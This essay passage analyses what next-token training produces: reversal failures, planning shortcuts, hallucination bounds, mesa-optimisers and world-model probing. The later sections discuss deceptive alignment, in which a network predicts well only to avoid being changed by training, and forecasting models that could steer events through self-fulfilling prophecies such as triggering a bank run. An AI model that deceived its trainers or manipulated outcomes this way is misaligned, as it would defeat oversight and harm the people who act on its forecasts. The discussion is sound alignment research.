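$$-\log p_\theta(B\mid A\text{ is}).$$

When a network is trained to predict B from A, the gradient changes what the network computes when it reads A so that B becomes more likely. This doesn't directly train the network to predict A from B.

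But the objective doesn't rule out learning the reverse. People often state the same fact in both orders, so a document that says "A is B" makes it more likely that another says "B is A". An ideal predictor would use this, but the trained networks failed to. GPT-4 can easily reverse the statement when "A is B" is in the prompt, so the failure is in recalling a fact stored in the weights, not in making the inference.

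This explanation also came after the discovery, which two members of the team made while working on another paper. Berglund and colleagues call their explanation a brief sketch. Better evidence comes from changing the objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model that learned by filling in blanks, and 0% for Llama. The two models differ in other ways, but a modified fine-tuning method also raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

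Another repair is to train on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, found that this made models far better at reversal tasks for the same amount of computation. They argue that collecting more text won't solve the problem, even with trillions of tokens, because most things come up rarely (Zipf's law), and a rarely mentioned fact may appear in only one order.

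### A shortcut that hides the first decision

Next-token training can also fail on a task that is easy to solve backwards. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan designed a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from the centre. The model reads the graph's connections in shuffled order, along with a start at the centre and a goal at the end of one arm, and then has to write out the path between them.

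Only the first step requires a decision, because after that each point leads to just one other. An easy way to choose that step is to trace the connections back from the goal to the centre. Training should reward a network for learning this method, but it also allows a shortcut.

During training the network always sees the correct previous steps, so it can predict the third step by looking up the second in the list and copying the point it leads to, without knowing where the goal is. It learns this quickly, and after that it can learn to plan only from predicting the first step. The first step is hard to learn by itself because the network must combine several lookups, and one wrong lookup usually leads to the wrong answer. With ten possible operations at each of five stages, there are 100,000 combinations, and a nearly correct one may do no better than a random guess.

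Bachmann and Nagarajan trained Transformers and Mamba models on 200,000 of these graphs until they fitted the training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models chose the right arm about as often as chance, or one time in five with five arms. When the researchers gave them the first step along a random arm, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, except on graphs with many arms. This confirms that the models had learned the shortcut.

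A model can look quite good at this task by ordinary measures. Suppose there are five arms of four steps each. A model that guesses the first step and gets the others right is correct on 80% of its next-token predictions when it sees the true previous steps. If it spreads its probability equally over the five arms, its average loss is

$$\frac{\log 5}{4}=0.40\text{ nats},$$

yet it finds the goal only 20% of the time.

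When Bachmann and Nagarajan had the models write the path backwards, from the goal to the centre, the models learned the task easily. This was still next-token training on correct earlier steps, so those steps aren't harmful in themselves. The earlier steps cause failure when they make the later steps easy and the hardest decision comes first. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried hiding the earlier steps, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the graph. This was usually too hard, but it worked on some of the easier graphs.

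Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same problem affects story writing, where an author may choose the backstory with the ending in mind. They haven't tested this, and the problem may be milder in ordinary text. Knowing a planned rhyme helps predict many of the words before it, while knowing the goal of a star graph helps predict only one step once the shortcut is available.

A more familiar criticism of next-token prediction is that small errors accumulate as a model generates text. If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is

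$$1-0.99^{200}=87\%.$$

This assumes that the model learned to predict each token well and that any error ruins the answer. A system that checks its work and backtracks could avoid many of these failures. On the star graphs, the model never learned to make the first decision, and after a wrong choice it follows the wrong arm perfectly. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no such system could recover a plan from the model. It might still find the path by trying every arm, but the search would then be choosing the arm, which the model never learned to do.

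### Why a good predictor states falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They argue that next-token training makes a base model produce errors like this even if everything in its training text is true.

A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid all falsehoods, but its loss would be very high because that phrase is rare in the training text. To get a low loss, a model has to state birthdays about as often as they appear in the text, including the birthdays of people it has never read about.

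The number of facts that appear only once gives an estimate of how often this will happen. If 20% of the birthday statements in a large sample are about people whose birthdays appear only once, then about 20% of further statements from the same source will be about people whose birthdays haven't appeared at all. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which builds on an idea of Alan Turing's. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, first applied it to false statements by language models. The 2025 paper extends the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

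$$\mathrm{err}+\delta\;\ge\;s-\frac{2}{m}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt N}.$$

Here err is the rate of false answers, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $s$ is the number of questions answered exactly once in those examples, divided by $N$. $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 if all the questions are about birthdays. With 100 million examples, $s=20\%$ and $\delta=0$, the model must give a false answer at least 18% of the time.

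The term $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration, over all the answers to which the model gives more than a certain probability. If the model assigns them a total probability of 70% and they actually occur 60% of the time, $\delta$ is 0.1. Scaling down the probabilities of all those answers would then lower the loss. So $\delta$ should be close to zero if training has reached a minimum and the network is flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment. This is how the argument connects the loss to false statements. It applies to any method that fits a probability distribution to text in this way, whether or not the model predicts one token at a time.

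The bound rests on the simplifying assumptions that the training text contains no errors, each fact can be written in only one way, and users ask the same mix of questions as the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. They also assume that each answer is random and independent of the others. That is reasonable for birthdays, but many facts follow patterns that let a model work out an answer it has never seen. *Embers of Autoregression* also reports more errors on the birthdays of rarely mentioned people, with GPT-4 giving the correct date for 99% of the most frequently mentioned public figures and 23% of the least mentioned.

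*Innovation* (2026) points out that the original argument doesn't define truth separately from the source of the training data. A model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating if it writes any statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version partly avoids this problem by classifying statements as valid or false separately from whether they appear in the training data.

In simulations for *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns found that false statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. They then deliberately made the models less well calibrated by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples. In some cases this halved the rate of false statements while increasing the KL divergence, which shows that a model can predict its training text less well yet make fewer false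 statements.

Kalai and colleagues accept that only base models that predict well must make false statements. Another system could avoid them by answering a fixed set of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. They blame the false answers that persist after fine-tuning largely on benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score. They propose telling models that a wrong answer loses, for example, nine points and a right one earns one point, which makes guessing worthwhile only above 90% confidence. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report that the problem persists in state-of-the-art models.

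### Harder doesn't mean impossible

*Embers of Autoregression* explicitly predicts which tasks are harder for a model, not which are impossible. Its experiments could therefore use simple prompts, as long as both versions of a task got the same kind, even though asking a model to work step by step often improves its accuracy. A claim that models can't do a task would require testing every reasonable way of prompting them.

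Stronger claims would have been wrong in most of these cases, because models can reverse a fact that is in the prompt, find the path when they write it backwards, and count letters by spelling out the word. These failures depend on how the training text and the prompt arrange the information, so rearranging it can remove them without changing the basic objective.

The objective predicts that accuracy will fall when the correct output is improbable, but not by how much. In one task, GPT-4 had to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it. Its accuracy was 83% when the result was an ordinary sentence and 2% when it was a random sequence of words. In another task, GPT-4 had to form acronyms, and its accuracy fell only from 76% when they spelled common words to 67% when they spelled rare ones.

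The training objective helps predict these failures because they involve computations that training shapes constantly. Throughout the training text, models practise favouring likely words, recalling what usually follows a name, copying an obvious next step, and stating facts about as often as people do. The objective alone is much less useful for predicting how models respond to unusual requests.

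## Being optimised for prediction and aiming at prediction

Training changes a network in ways that make it better at predicting text. This produces a good predictor, but we can't infer from this whether the network aims to predict well, or whether it aims at anything.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on a criterion represented inside it. A designer optimises a bottle cap to keep water in the bottle, but the cap is not an optimiser because it does no searching itself. To tell whether something is an optimiser, we have to know how it works inside, not just what it achieves.

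Gradient descent is an optimiser by this definition, since it searches through settings of the weights for a low loss. The network it produces may or may not be an optimiser too. If it is, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser and call the criterion it uses the mesa-objective. No programmer chooses the mesa-objective, so it can differ from the training objective. In their example, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might have learned to head for doors or for red things, and nobody could tell which until it entered a maze with blue doors.

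A predictor's loss doesn't show whether it is an optimiser. Suppose two programs predict the next word after "She ordered a cup of", in text where "tea" follows 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%. The first counts how often each word followed in past cases and prints the proportions. The second starts from the same proportions, calculates the expected loss of many possible predictions, and prints the one with the lowest. Both print 70/30, so their loss is the same. An engineer could have selected either program for its low loss, and both compute predictions, but only the second program chooses its output to lower its loss.

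Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the loss used to train language models is a proper scoring rule with its sign reversed. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. So on ordinary text, a system that aims at low loss can behave identically to one that simply computes good probabilities.

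Internal search also isn't quite the same as having a goal. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system a coherent objective, but accept that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to represent two candidate rhymes and select one, which is at most a small search that ends when the line ends.

### Why selection for low loss doesn't imply an aim

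Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that, in reinforcement learning, the fact that training selects for something doesn't imply that the trained system will try to get it. Reinforcement learning uses a number called the reward, which plays roughly the same role as the loss in pretraining.

Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as "if there is rubbish ahead, pick it up". If none of those computations concerned the button, the press cannot strengthen button-seeking. Selecting for reward selects equally for whatever reliably accompanies it, such as rubbish ending up in bins. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting the reward.

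Turner notes briefly that a similar lesson applies to the loss, and the argument carries over easily. The network never receives its loss as an input, and only the training program uses it, to adjust the weights. If a network expects a closing quotation mark after an opening one, training strengthens that expectation because it lowers the loss, whether or not anything in the network represents the loss. A network that aimed at low loss, as a reward optimiser aims at high reward, would choose bad predictions with a low recorded loss over good predictions with a high one. That choice never arises in ordinary pretraining, because the network cannot alter the recorded loss.

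The pressure towards accurate prediction is stronger than the example of Turner's robot suggests. A reinforcement learner gets feedback only on actions it tries, so it may never find out what pressing the button would do. Next-token training supplies the actual next token at every position, whatever the network predicted. This feedback is a good reason to expect accurate probabilities on common kinds of text, but it is no evidence that the network aims at prediction, since both tea programs give accurate probabilities.

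The argument refutes the inference but does not prove the opposite conclusion. Turner expects generally intelligent agents to care somewhat about reward, though less than about other things, and the essay covers only a class of methods that adjust behaviour directly from reward. A simple training method could also still produce a complex network, such as one that plans.

### The analogy with evolution

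Evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes, yet people often decide not to have children. Turner and Hubinger et al. both use this example. Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, develops it at greater length to answer the claim that language models are "just" next-token predictors.

Alexander describes several levels of optimisation in humans. Evolution shaped the genome, which equips the brain to learn from experience. According to predictive coding, a prominent theory, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting itself when it is wrong. But people doing arithmetic think about carrying the one, not about reproduction or their next sensation. Alexander argues that next-token training can likewise produce a network whose internal processing has little to do with tokens as such.

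Alexander's example is research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts line breaks. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains and compare that count with the expected length. He says it represents counts as positions along a helical curve in six dimensions, and compares them by rotating such curves. A separate feature for each possible count would take about 100 features. A single feature that rose with the count would need finer control than the network has, and would be hard to compare with the expected length.

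This mechanism measures and compares lengths. Alexander's account of it includes no step that estimates a loss or tests which rival prediction would score best, so it resembles the counting program more than the searching one. But it is a single mechanism for a narrow task, in a model that has also been fine-tuned. Finding it doesn't rule out aims elsewhere in the network.

The analogy has well-known weaknesses, some of which its users admit. Alexander concedes that it is slightly off because it mixes two levels. In his scheme, evolution corresponds to the AI companies, which select their products for profit, and next-token training corresponds to the brain's sensory prediction. Hubinger and colleagues don't expect the analogy to hold up under intense scrutiny. They also describe an "information funnel" in evolution that training lacks. Evolution selects DNA, which determines the brain's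 structure only indirectly, and this favours producing behaviour through compact, general methods such as search. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly, so it doesn't create the same pressure.

How much these differences matter depends on what someone uses the analogy to show. Turner needs only one case where selecting for something didn't produce an aim at it, and humans are such a case, however much they differ from networks. But someone who argues that pretraining will probably produce minds with their own goals, because evolution did, needs the two processes to be similar, and the information funnel is a reason to doubt that they are.

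Animals survive by changing their circumstances, for instance by finding food or driving off rivals, so evolution rewards behaviour that steers events. In pretraining, however, a network can't change the text it has to predict.

### Would a predictor make text easier to predict?

If a powerful system really aimed at low loss, it might lower its loss by changing the world. It could encourage people to write repetitive text, for example. Pretraining on a fixed dataset gives no reward for this, and the mathematics is short. Let $p(c,x)$ be how often context $c$ followed by token $x$ occurs in the data, and $q_\theta(x\mid c)$ the probability that the network gives to that token. The loss and its gradient are

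$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{c,x}p(c,x)\log q_\theta(x\mid c),\qquad \nabla_\theta L=-\sum_{c,x}p(c,x)\,\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta(x\mid c).$$

If the network's outputs could change the text, $p$ would also depend on $\theta$, and the gradient would gain a second part:

$$-\sum_{c,x}\big[\nabla_\theta\,p_\theta(c,x)\big]\log q_\theta(x\mid c).$$

This part would reward weights that made predictable text more common. With a fixed dataset it is exactly zero.

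Preparing for later tokens, as in pre-caching, changes only what the network computes and leaves the tokens themselves the same.

Trying to steer would actually raise the loss. Suppose that at some point in the data a stock phrase, which is easy to continue, comes next 1% of the time. A network that gave it 20%, so as to lead the text towards easy material, would increase its expected loss there by

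$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.20}+0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.80}=0.181\text{ nats}.$$

It would get nothing back, because the next token comes from the dataset in any case.

However, this penalty applies only to text like the training text. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, consider what happens when people ask a model about the future and act on the answer. The model's own predictions never influenced its training data, so training gave it no incentive to take such influence into account. Nor did training give it an incentive to ignore the influence, because the data contain no case in which its prediction would be expected to influence events but didn't. What the model does therefore depends on how it generalises, and it has plenty to generalise from, since people often write about how forecasts affect the things they forecast. The text may even show the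 influence of a close predecessor of the model.

### When forecasts change what happens

Abram Demski's "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) is a story about a general-purpose prediction machine and whether it would learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies. The usual theory of forecasting doesn't cover this case, because its guarantee of honesty assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event. McCarthy stated this condition explicitly in 1956, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025).

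Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether there will be a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability $r$, the actual probability of a run is

$$f(r)=r-\tfrac32\,(r-0.1)(r-0.6)(r-0.9).$$

A forecast is a fixed point if it is correct once people have reacted to it. There are three here, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Putting these and two other forecasts into the cross-entropy loss gives:

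| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 8.6% | 0.301 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 |
| 97% | 93.6% | 0.252 |

Announcing about 97% gives the lowest loss, even though this forecast is inaccurate and makes a run very likely. Announcing 10% would be accurate and would probably save the bank, but it has a higher loss because a 10% risk leaves more doubt about the outcome.

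Here, a searching program that predicted readers' reactions and took them into account would announce 97%, but nothing would lead a program that only aimed to match the frequency of past runs to do so.

Ordinary gradient training doesn't lead to 97% either, even though the forecasts now affect events. After each forecast, it treats the outcome as given and moves the next forecast towards what happened. If the AI starts at 50%, the actual chance is 47.6%, so its forecasts drift down and settle near 10%. If it starts at 70%, the actual chance is 71.8%, so they drift up to about 90%. At 97%, the actual chance is lower than the forecast, so training pulls it back down. Where the AI ends up depends on its starting point, not on the loss at the endpoint. This assumes small steps and many similar banks, and Oesterheld and colleagues note that in general such learning may not converge.

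So this kind of training can produce a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy even if nothing is aiming at one. An AI that settles on 90% gives accurate forecasts and helps cause most of the runs.

Other ways of training on the same score do reward steering. A policy-gradient method samples forecasts and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so a forecast gets credit even when it scores well because of its effect on readers. Engineers could also reward steering by accident. If they compared learning algorithms by total score over a long period in which forecasts affected events, they would tend to pick algorithms that steered.

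The problem extends beyond the bank example. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with a single fixed point in which some other forecast scores better. They also generated 1,000 random cases with five outcomes, and in the 948 they solved, the best-scoring forecast was on average a distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. With two outcomes, a designer can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired, but the rule must reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. No proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are more than two outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) likewise shows that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating events.

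### Indifference and its limits

The fixed-dataset argument supports the view that a pure predictor has no preferences about how the world turns out. The pseudonymous writer porby calls a version of this "goal agnosticism". Such a predictor can still write the words of a very determined character, because those words may be the most likely continuation of the prompt.

The view is well supported as an account of what pretraining rewards. The strongest reply is that a network could predict well and also have other aims, even though pretraining doesn't reward steering. Such an aim would only have to avoid raising the loss noticeably, and models with equal loss can differ in many other ways.

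This could happen in at least two ways. An aim might affect the output only in situations that the training text hardly ever contains. Or a network might predict well as a means to something else, because it had worked out that training would change it if it predicted poorly. Hubinger and others call the second possibility deceptive alignment. It would require the network to represent that it is a network in training. The 2023 paper suggests that pretraining gives only a weak incentive to learn this, although knowing how developers collect training data, or how AI systems behave, would eventually help to predict some text.

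We can't infer what is likely from these possibilities alone. Training doesn't favour an aim that never affects the model's predictions, so something else has to explain how the aim arose. It might be a by-product of computations that do help with prediction, but then we would need to identify those computations and explain why they would generalise into an aim.

Hubinger and colleagues list nine things a capable language model might be internally, including a loose collection of heuristics, an agent minimising its loss, a deceptive agent seeking power, and a predictive model of the world. They set aside heuristics and three other candidates, arguing that these wouldn't support human-level performance on a wide range of tasks. That seems too quick, because some of the bracket classifiers apparently kept a crude shortcut despite near-perfect scores. A large model could well combine an accurate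 picture of the world with many leftover heuristics.

A model could also steer events without any aim beyond making its current prediction accurate. In another example from the 2023 paper, investors use a model to predict a share price a year ahead, and the model takes their reaction into account. It might predict a fall that causes a sell-off and so comes true. If it chose among self-consistent predictions by how certain they were to come true, it would favour highly predictable futures, and the researchers observe that dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

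*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a follow-up to an earlier discussion of the Predict-O-Matic, raises the possibility that a model could make self-fulfilling prophecies without a detailed picture of itself, just by believing that extremely accurate predictors exist.

One proposed way to keep a model from taking its forecast's influence into account is to ask what would happen if nobody read the forecast, perhaps because a random number generator had selected it to be ignored. But other AI systems might predict the forecast and act on it anyway. The model might also conclude that a world in which people ignore a powerful predictor must be unusual in other ways. Another remedy is to ask only about the past, which the forecast can't affect. Hubinger and colleagues would most like a predictor that never takes its own influence into account, but they find this property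 hard to define and don't know whether realistic training would favour it.

### What simplicity suggests

Since the loss leaves several kinds of network possible, people turn to inductive bias to decide which is most likely. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues gave two reasons to expect optimisers. One is that search can be a compact way to describe complicated behaviour. A list of every turn through a long maze takes more space than a short program that can solve any maze. The other is that search copes well with variety. In their toy model, training has a total of $P$ bits of optimisation to spend, where each bit halves the remaining options, and there are $N$ kinds of situation that each need different behaviour. Building a network that can do $x$ bits of search for itself costs $f(x)$. The total optimisation applied to each situation is then

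$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

Suppose $P$ is 10,000 bits and the ability to do 10 bits of search uses 5,000 of them. With 100 kinds of situation, a network without search gets 100 bits for each, and a network with search gets only 60. With 10,000 kinds, the network without search gets 1 bit for each, and the network with search gets 10.5. Web text is extremely varied, so by this reasoning it favours search.

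However, the model assumes that nothing learned in one situation helps in another, whereas much of what a network learns about language applies almost everywhere. It also assumes that training can find a network that searches, which may be hard if a partial search procedure, like a partly working method of factoring, is hardly better than none. A Transformer's fixed number of layers also acts as a time limit. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to favour ready-made heuristics over search, although a network that can store intermediate results, as Transformers can at earlier positions, has more room to search.

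Even if training does favour search, the network needn't search for ways to lower its loss. A network that predicts chess games might search for strong moves because strong players make them. It would then be an optimiser by the 2019 definition, but it would optimise for strong chess moves rather than low prediction loss.

A separate argument concerns which overall goal would be simplest for a network to have. The goal of satisfying human preferences may take a lot of information to specify, so a network might be simpler if it had some simple goal of its own, worked out what people want, and acted as if it shared their goal. Hubinger and colleagues argue in the 2023 paper that this is much less of a worry for prediction, because any good predictor already needs a detailed model of the world, and specifying the goal of predicting the data takes very little extra information. They therefore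 consider prediction the easiest goal to instil among the safe and competitive approaches they know of.

They also give a reason for doubt. A predictor needs some rule for what counts as its data in unfamiliar circumstances, such as "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022". An agent seeking power wouldn't need a fixed rule, because it could adopt whichever one served it best at the time. But it would need a definition of what it was seeking, and they leave open whether that definition takes more information than the predictor's rule.

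Nobody can make this comparison numerically, because nobody knows how to measure the lengths of the explanations in a real network. Small differences in length matter a lot, since ten extra bits make an explanation 1,024 times less likely under the $2^{-K}$ weighting described earlier. Which rule counts as simpler may also depend on the network, as the bracket experiments suggested. Simplicity arguments are therefore weak evidence on either side, though they show that the case for hidden goals is harder to make for prediction than for more complicated objectives.

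There is little direct evidence about what a network aims at. The line-break and rhyming studies trace how models compute particular tokens, but don't test whether a model compares possible outputs by their expected loss. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. They also warned that it would be hard to tell whether a given model was an optimiser without a precise general definition of one.

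A behavioural test would be easier to run. Researchers could give a base model documents about banks like the one above, some in which the newspaper publishes the forecast and some in which it stays sealed, and see whether the model moves from the accurate forecast to the one with the lowest loss when the forecast is published. But some of the forecasters in the model's training text wanted to influence their readers. If the model wrote 97%, it might be aiming at a low loss, or it might be predicting what such a forecaster would write.

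## Does predicting goal-directed writers require modelling their goals?

A forecaster who wants to calm a bank's customers writes differently from one who wants to alarm them. A model that could tell which of them was writing would predict the next words better. People often generalise from such cases and argue that a good enough predictor of human text must represent the goals of the people who wrote it. The argument has four steps:

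1. People write to achieve goals, such as selling a car or winning an argument.
2. Their goals affect which words they write next.
3. A predictor that infers those goals from the earlier text can therefore reach a lower loss than one that ignores them.
4. Training for low loss will therefore produce networks that represent writers' goals.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, develops the argument from a standard picture of human action. A writer has beliefs $B$ about the world and desires $D$ about how it should be, forms an intention $I$ to communicate something, and produces a text $U$. The probability of a text adds up all the states of mind that could have led to it:

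$$p(U)=\sum_{B,D,I}p(B,D)\;p(I\mid B,D)\;p(U\mid I)$$

Training data contain only $U$, but Andreas expects models to develop internal counterparts of the other three because these help predict $U$. His claim is weaker than step 4, though. He says that current models sometimes infer rough, partial representations of beliefs, desires and intentions, which then influence the text they generate.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made a broader version of this argument. Yudkowsky reports in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that Sutskever described learning to predict text as learning to predict the causal processes that produced it. Those processes needn't be mental. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of doctors who record the symptoms of a new disease without understanding it. A network that has to predict each symptom from the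 earlier ones would do better with a theory of the disease. Goals are only one kind of hidden cause, so a network could represent diseases or chessboards well and still represent what people want poorly.

### What it is worth to know the writer

Suppose two equally common writers answer a series of yes-or-no questions. One wants to please and says "yes" 90% of the time. The other wants to be left alone and says "yes" 10% of the time. A predictor that ignores who is writing can do no better than 50/50, which costs $\log 2=0.693$ nats per answer. If it knows the writer, the cost is

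$$-0.9\log 0.9-0.1\log 0.1=0.325\text{ nats}.$$

The text doesn't name the writer, but the earlier answers are evidence of who it is. By Bayes' rule, after $y$ yeses and $n$ noes the odds in favour of the eager writer are $9^{\,y-n}$ to 1. After a single "yes", the eager writer is 90% likely to be answering, so the next answer will be "yes" with probability $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=82\%$.

| Earlier answers the predictor has seen | Expected loss on the next answer (nats) |
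|---|---|
| None | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.471 |
| 2 | 0.408 |
| 3 | 0.366 |
| 4 | 0.349 |
| Writer known | 0.325 |

This predictor's total expected loss is at most 0.693 nats higher than if it had known the writer from the start, however long the series, because telling two equally likely writers apart takes only 0.693 nats of information. A predictor that ignores the writer incurs an extra 0.368 nats of loss on every answer, or about 37 nats over 100 answers. Inferring a goal therefore reduces loss substantially when the goal affects much of a long text.

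But a crude shortcut can achieve much of this improvement. A predictor that uses only the previous answer, and assigns 82% probability to the same answer again, has a loss of 0.471 nats, which achieves 60% of the possible improvement. A predictor that keeps a running count of yeses minus noes achieves all the improvement available from the earlier answers, and few people would call that count a representation of someone's wish to be left alone. Any information that distinguishes the writers can lower the loss, whatever its form, but only to the extent that it helps predict the words that follow.

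The same arithmetic explains how a model with no fixed point of view can write a consistent text. If a model samples its own answers, the first is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". Once it has written "yes", another "yes" is much more likely, and the text soon reads like the work of one writer. Andreas gives the example of a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". If the model samples "sentient" next, it then has to predict what else someone with that belief would write.

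### Hidden states in simple worlds

A predictor's belief state is the set of probabilities it should give to each possible writer, or to each possible state of any hidden process. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tested whether networks compute such states. The researchers trained Transformers on sequences from random processes with hidden states, and calculated which belief states an ideal predictor would pass through. For one process, these states form a fractal when plotted in two dimensions, and a linear projection of the network's activations closely resembled it.

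As in the studies of rhyme, researchers have to alter a network's activations as well as read them to find out whether the network uses the information they contain.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on 20 million games of the board game Othello, recorded only as lists of moves. The move it ranked highest was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. When the training data excluded every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%, so the network can't have been reproducing memorised games. A small probe could read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network.

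They then altered the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The method worked at least as well for boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

At first, only non-linear probes could read the Othello board well. According to Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes also work if they classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A probe may therefore fail only because researchers chose the wrong categories, and this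 problem is likely to be worse for goals, which have no agreed list of categories. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, also learned the board layout.

These results support the general idea that prediction can produce representations of hidden causes, but they don't show whether those causes can include goals, because the moves in the 20 million games were chosen at random rather than to win.

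Karvonen trained networks of 25 and 50 million parameters to predict the characters in 16 million Lichess games, played by people who were trying to win. In the larger network, a linear probe identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% in an untrained network. When he erased a piece from the network's internal representation of the board, 92% of its moves were legal on the altered board, up from 41% without the erasure.

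He also looked for something the list of moves never states, namely how good the players were. A probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. Karvonen then averaged the network's activations over games by strong players, subtracted the average for weak players, and added or subtracted this difference while the network played Stockfish at its weakest level:

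| Starting position | Win rate, unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The games in the second row open with 20 random moves, which makes the players look terrible. Karvonen suggests that the network therefore predicts more terrible moves. Adding skill to its activations partly corrects this inference. So the network estimated a trait of the writers and used the estimate to predict what they would write. But skill is not a goal. Strong and weak players both want to win, and the network didn't have to infer this because it was true of nearly everyone in the data.

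### A taxi driver with a bad map

The most serious challenge to inferring a good internal model from lower loss comes from Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They study worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. They prove that a model has recovered such a world perfectly if it always identifies exactly which tokens are allowed next, but a model that is nearly always right may have recovered almost nothing of that world.

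In their example, two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all the columns are full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven doesn't track the board, but its choices are legal in more than 99% of positions because a column is rarely full. If the players chose columns at random, the model's loss would also be close to the entropy floor.

In a more realistic case, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on routes through Manhattan, some on shortest routes and others on random walks. Each route listed the starting point, the destination and then every turn. The researchers tested whether a network allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same place, and whether it identified the continuations that were possible from one place but not from another. They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's turn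 with the legal turn it ranked lowest.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is a legal turn | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Treats the same place as the same (perfect = 1) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Tells different places apart (perfect = 1) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
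| Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns | 6% | 100% |
| Valid routes with detours at 75% of turns | 0% | 51% |

The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time, but a few detours were enough to make it fail. Even the random-walk network seemed to represent the city inaccurately. The map the researchers drew from its routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

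In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk network's activations and reached a different conclusion. They could identify the taxi's position accurately for 99.6% of intersections, and could usually predict where each turn would lead. They also changed the position represented in the activations from one intersection to another. Both intersections were one move from the destination, but on different sides of it. The network's next turn was then correct for the new position in 93% of cases, compared with none when they left the activations alone.

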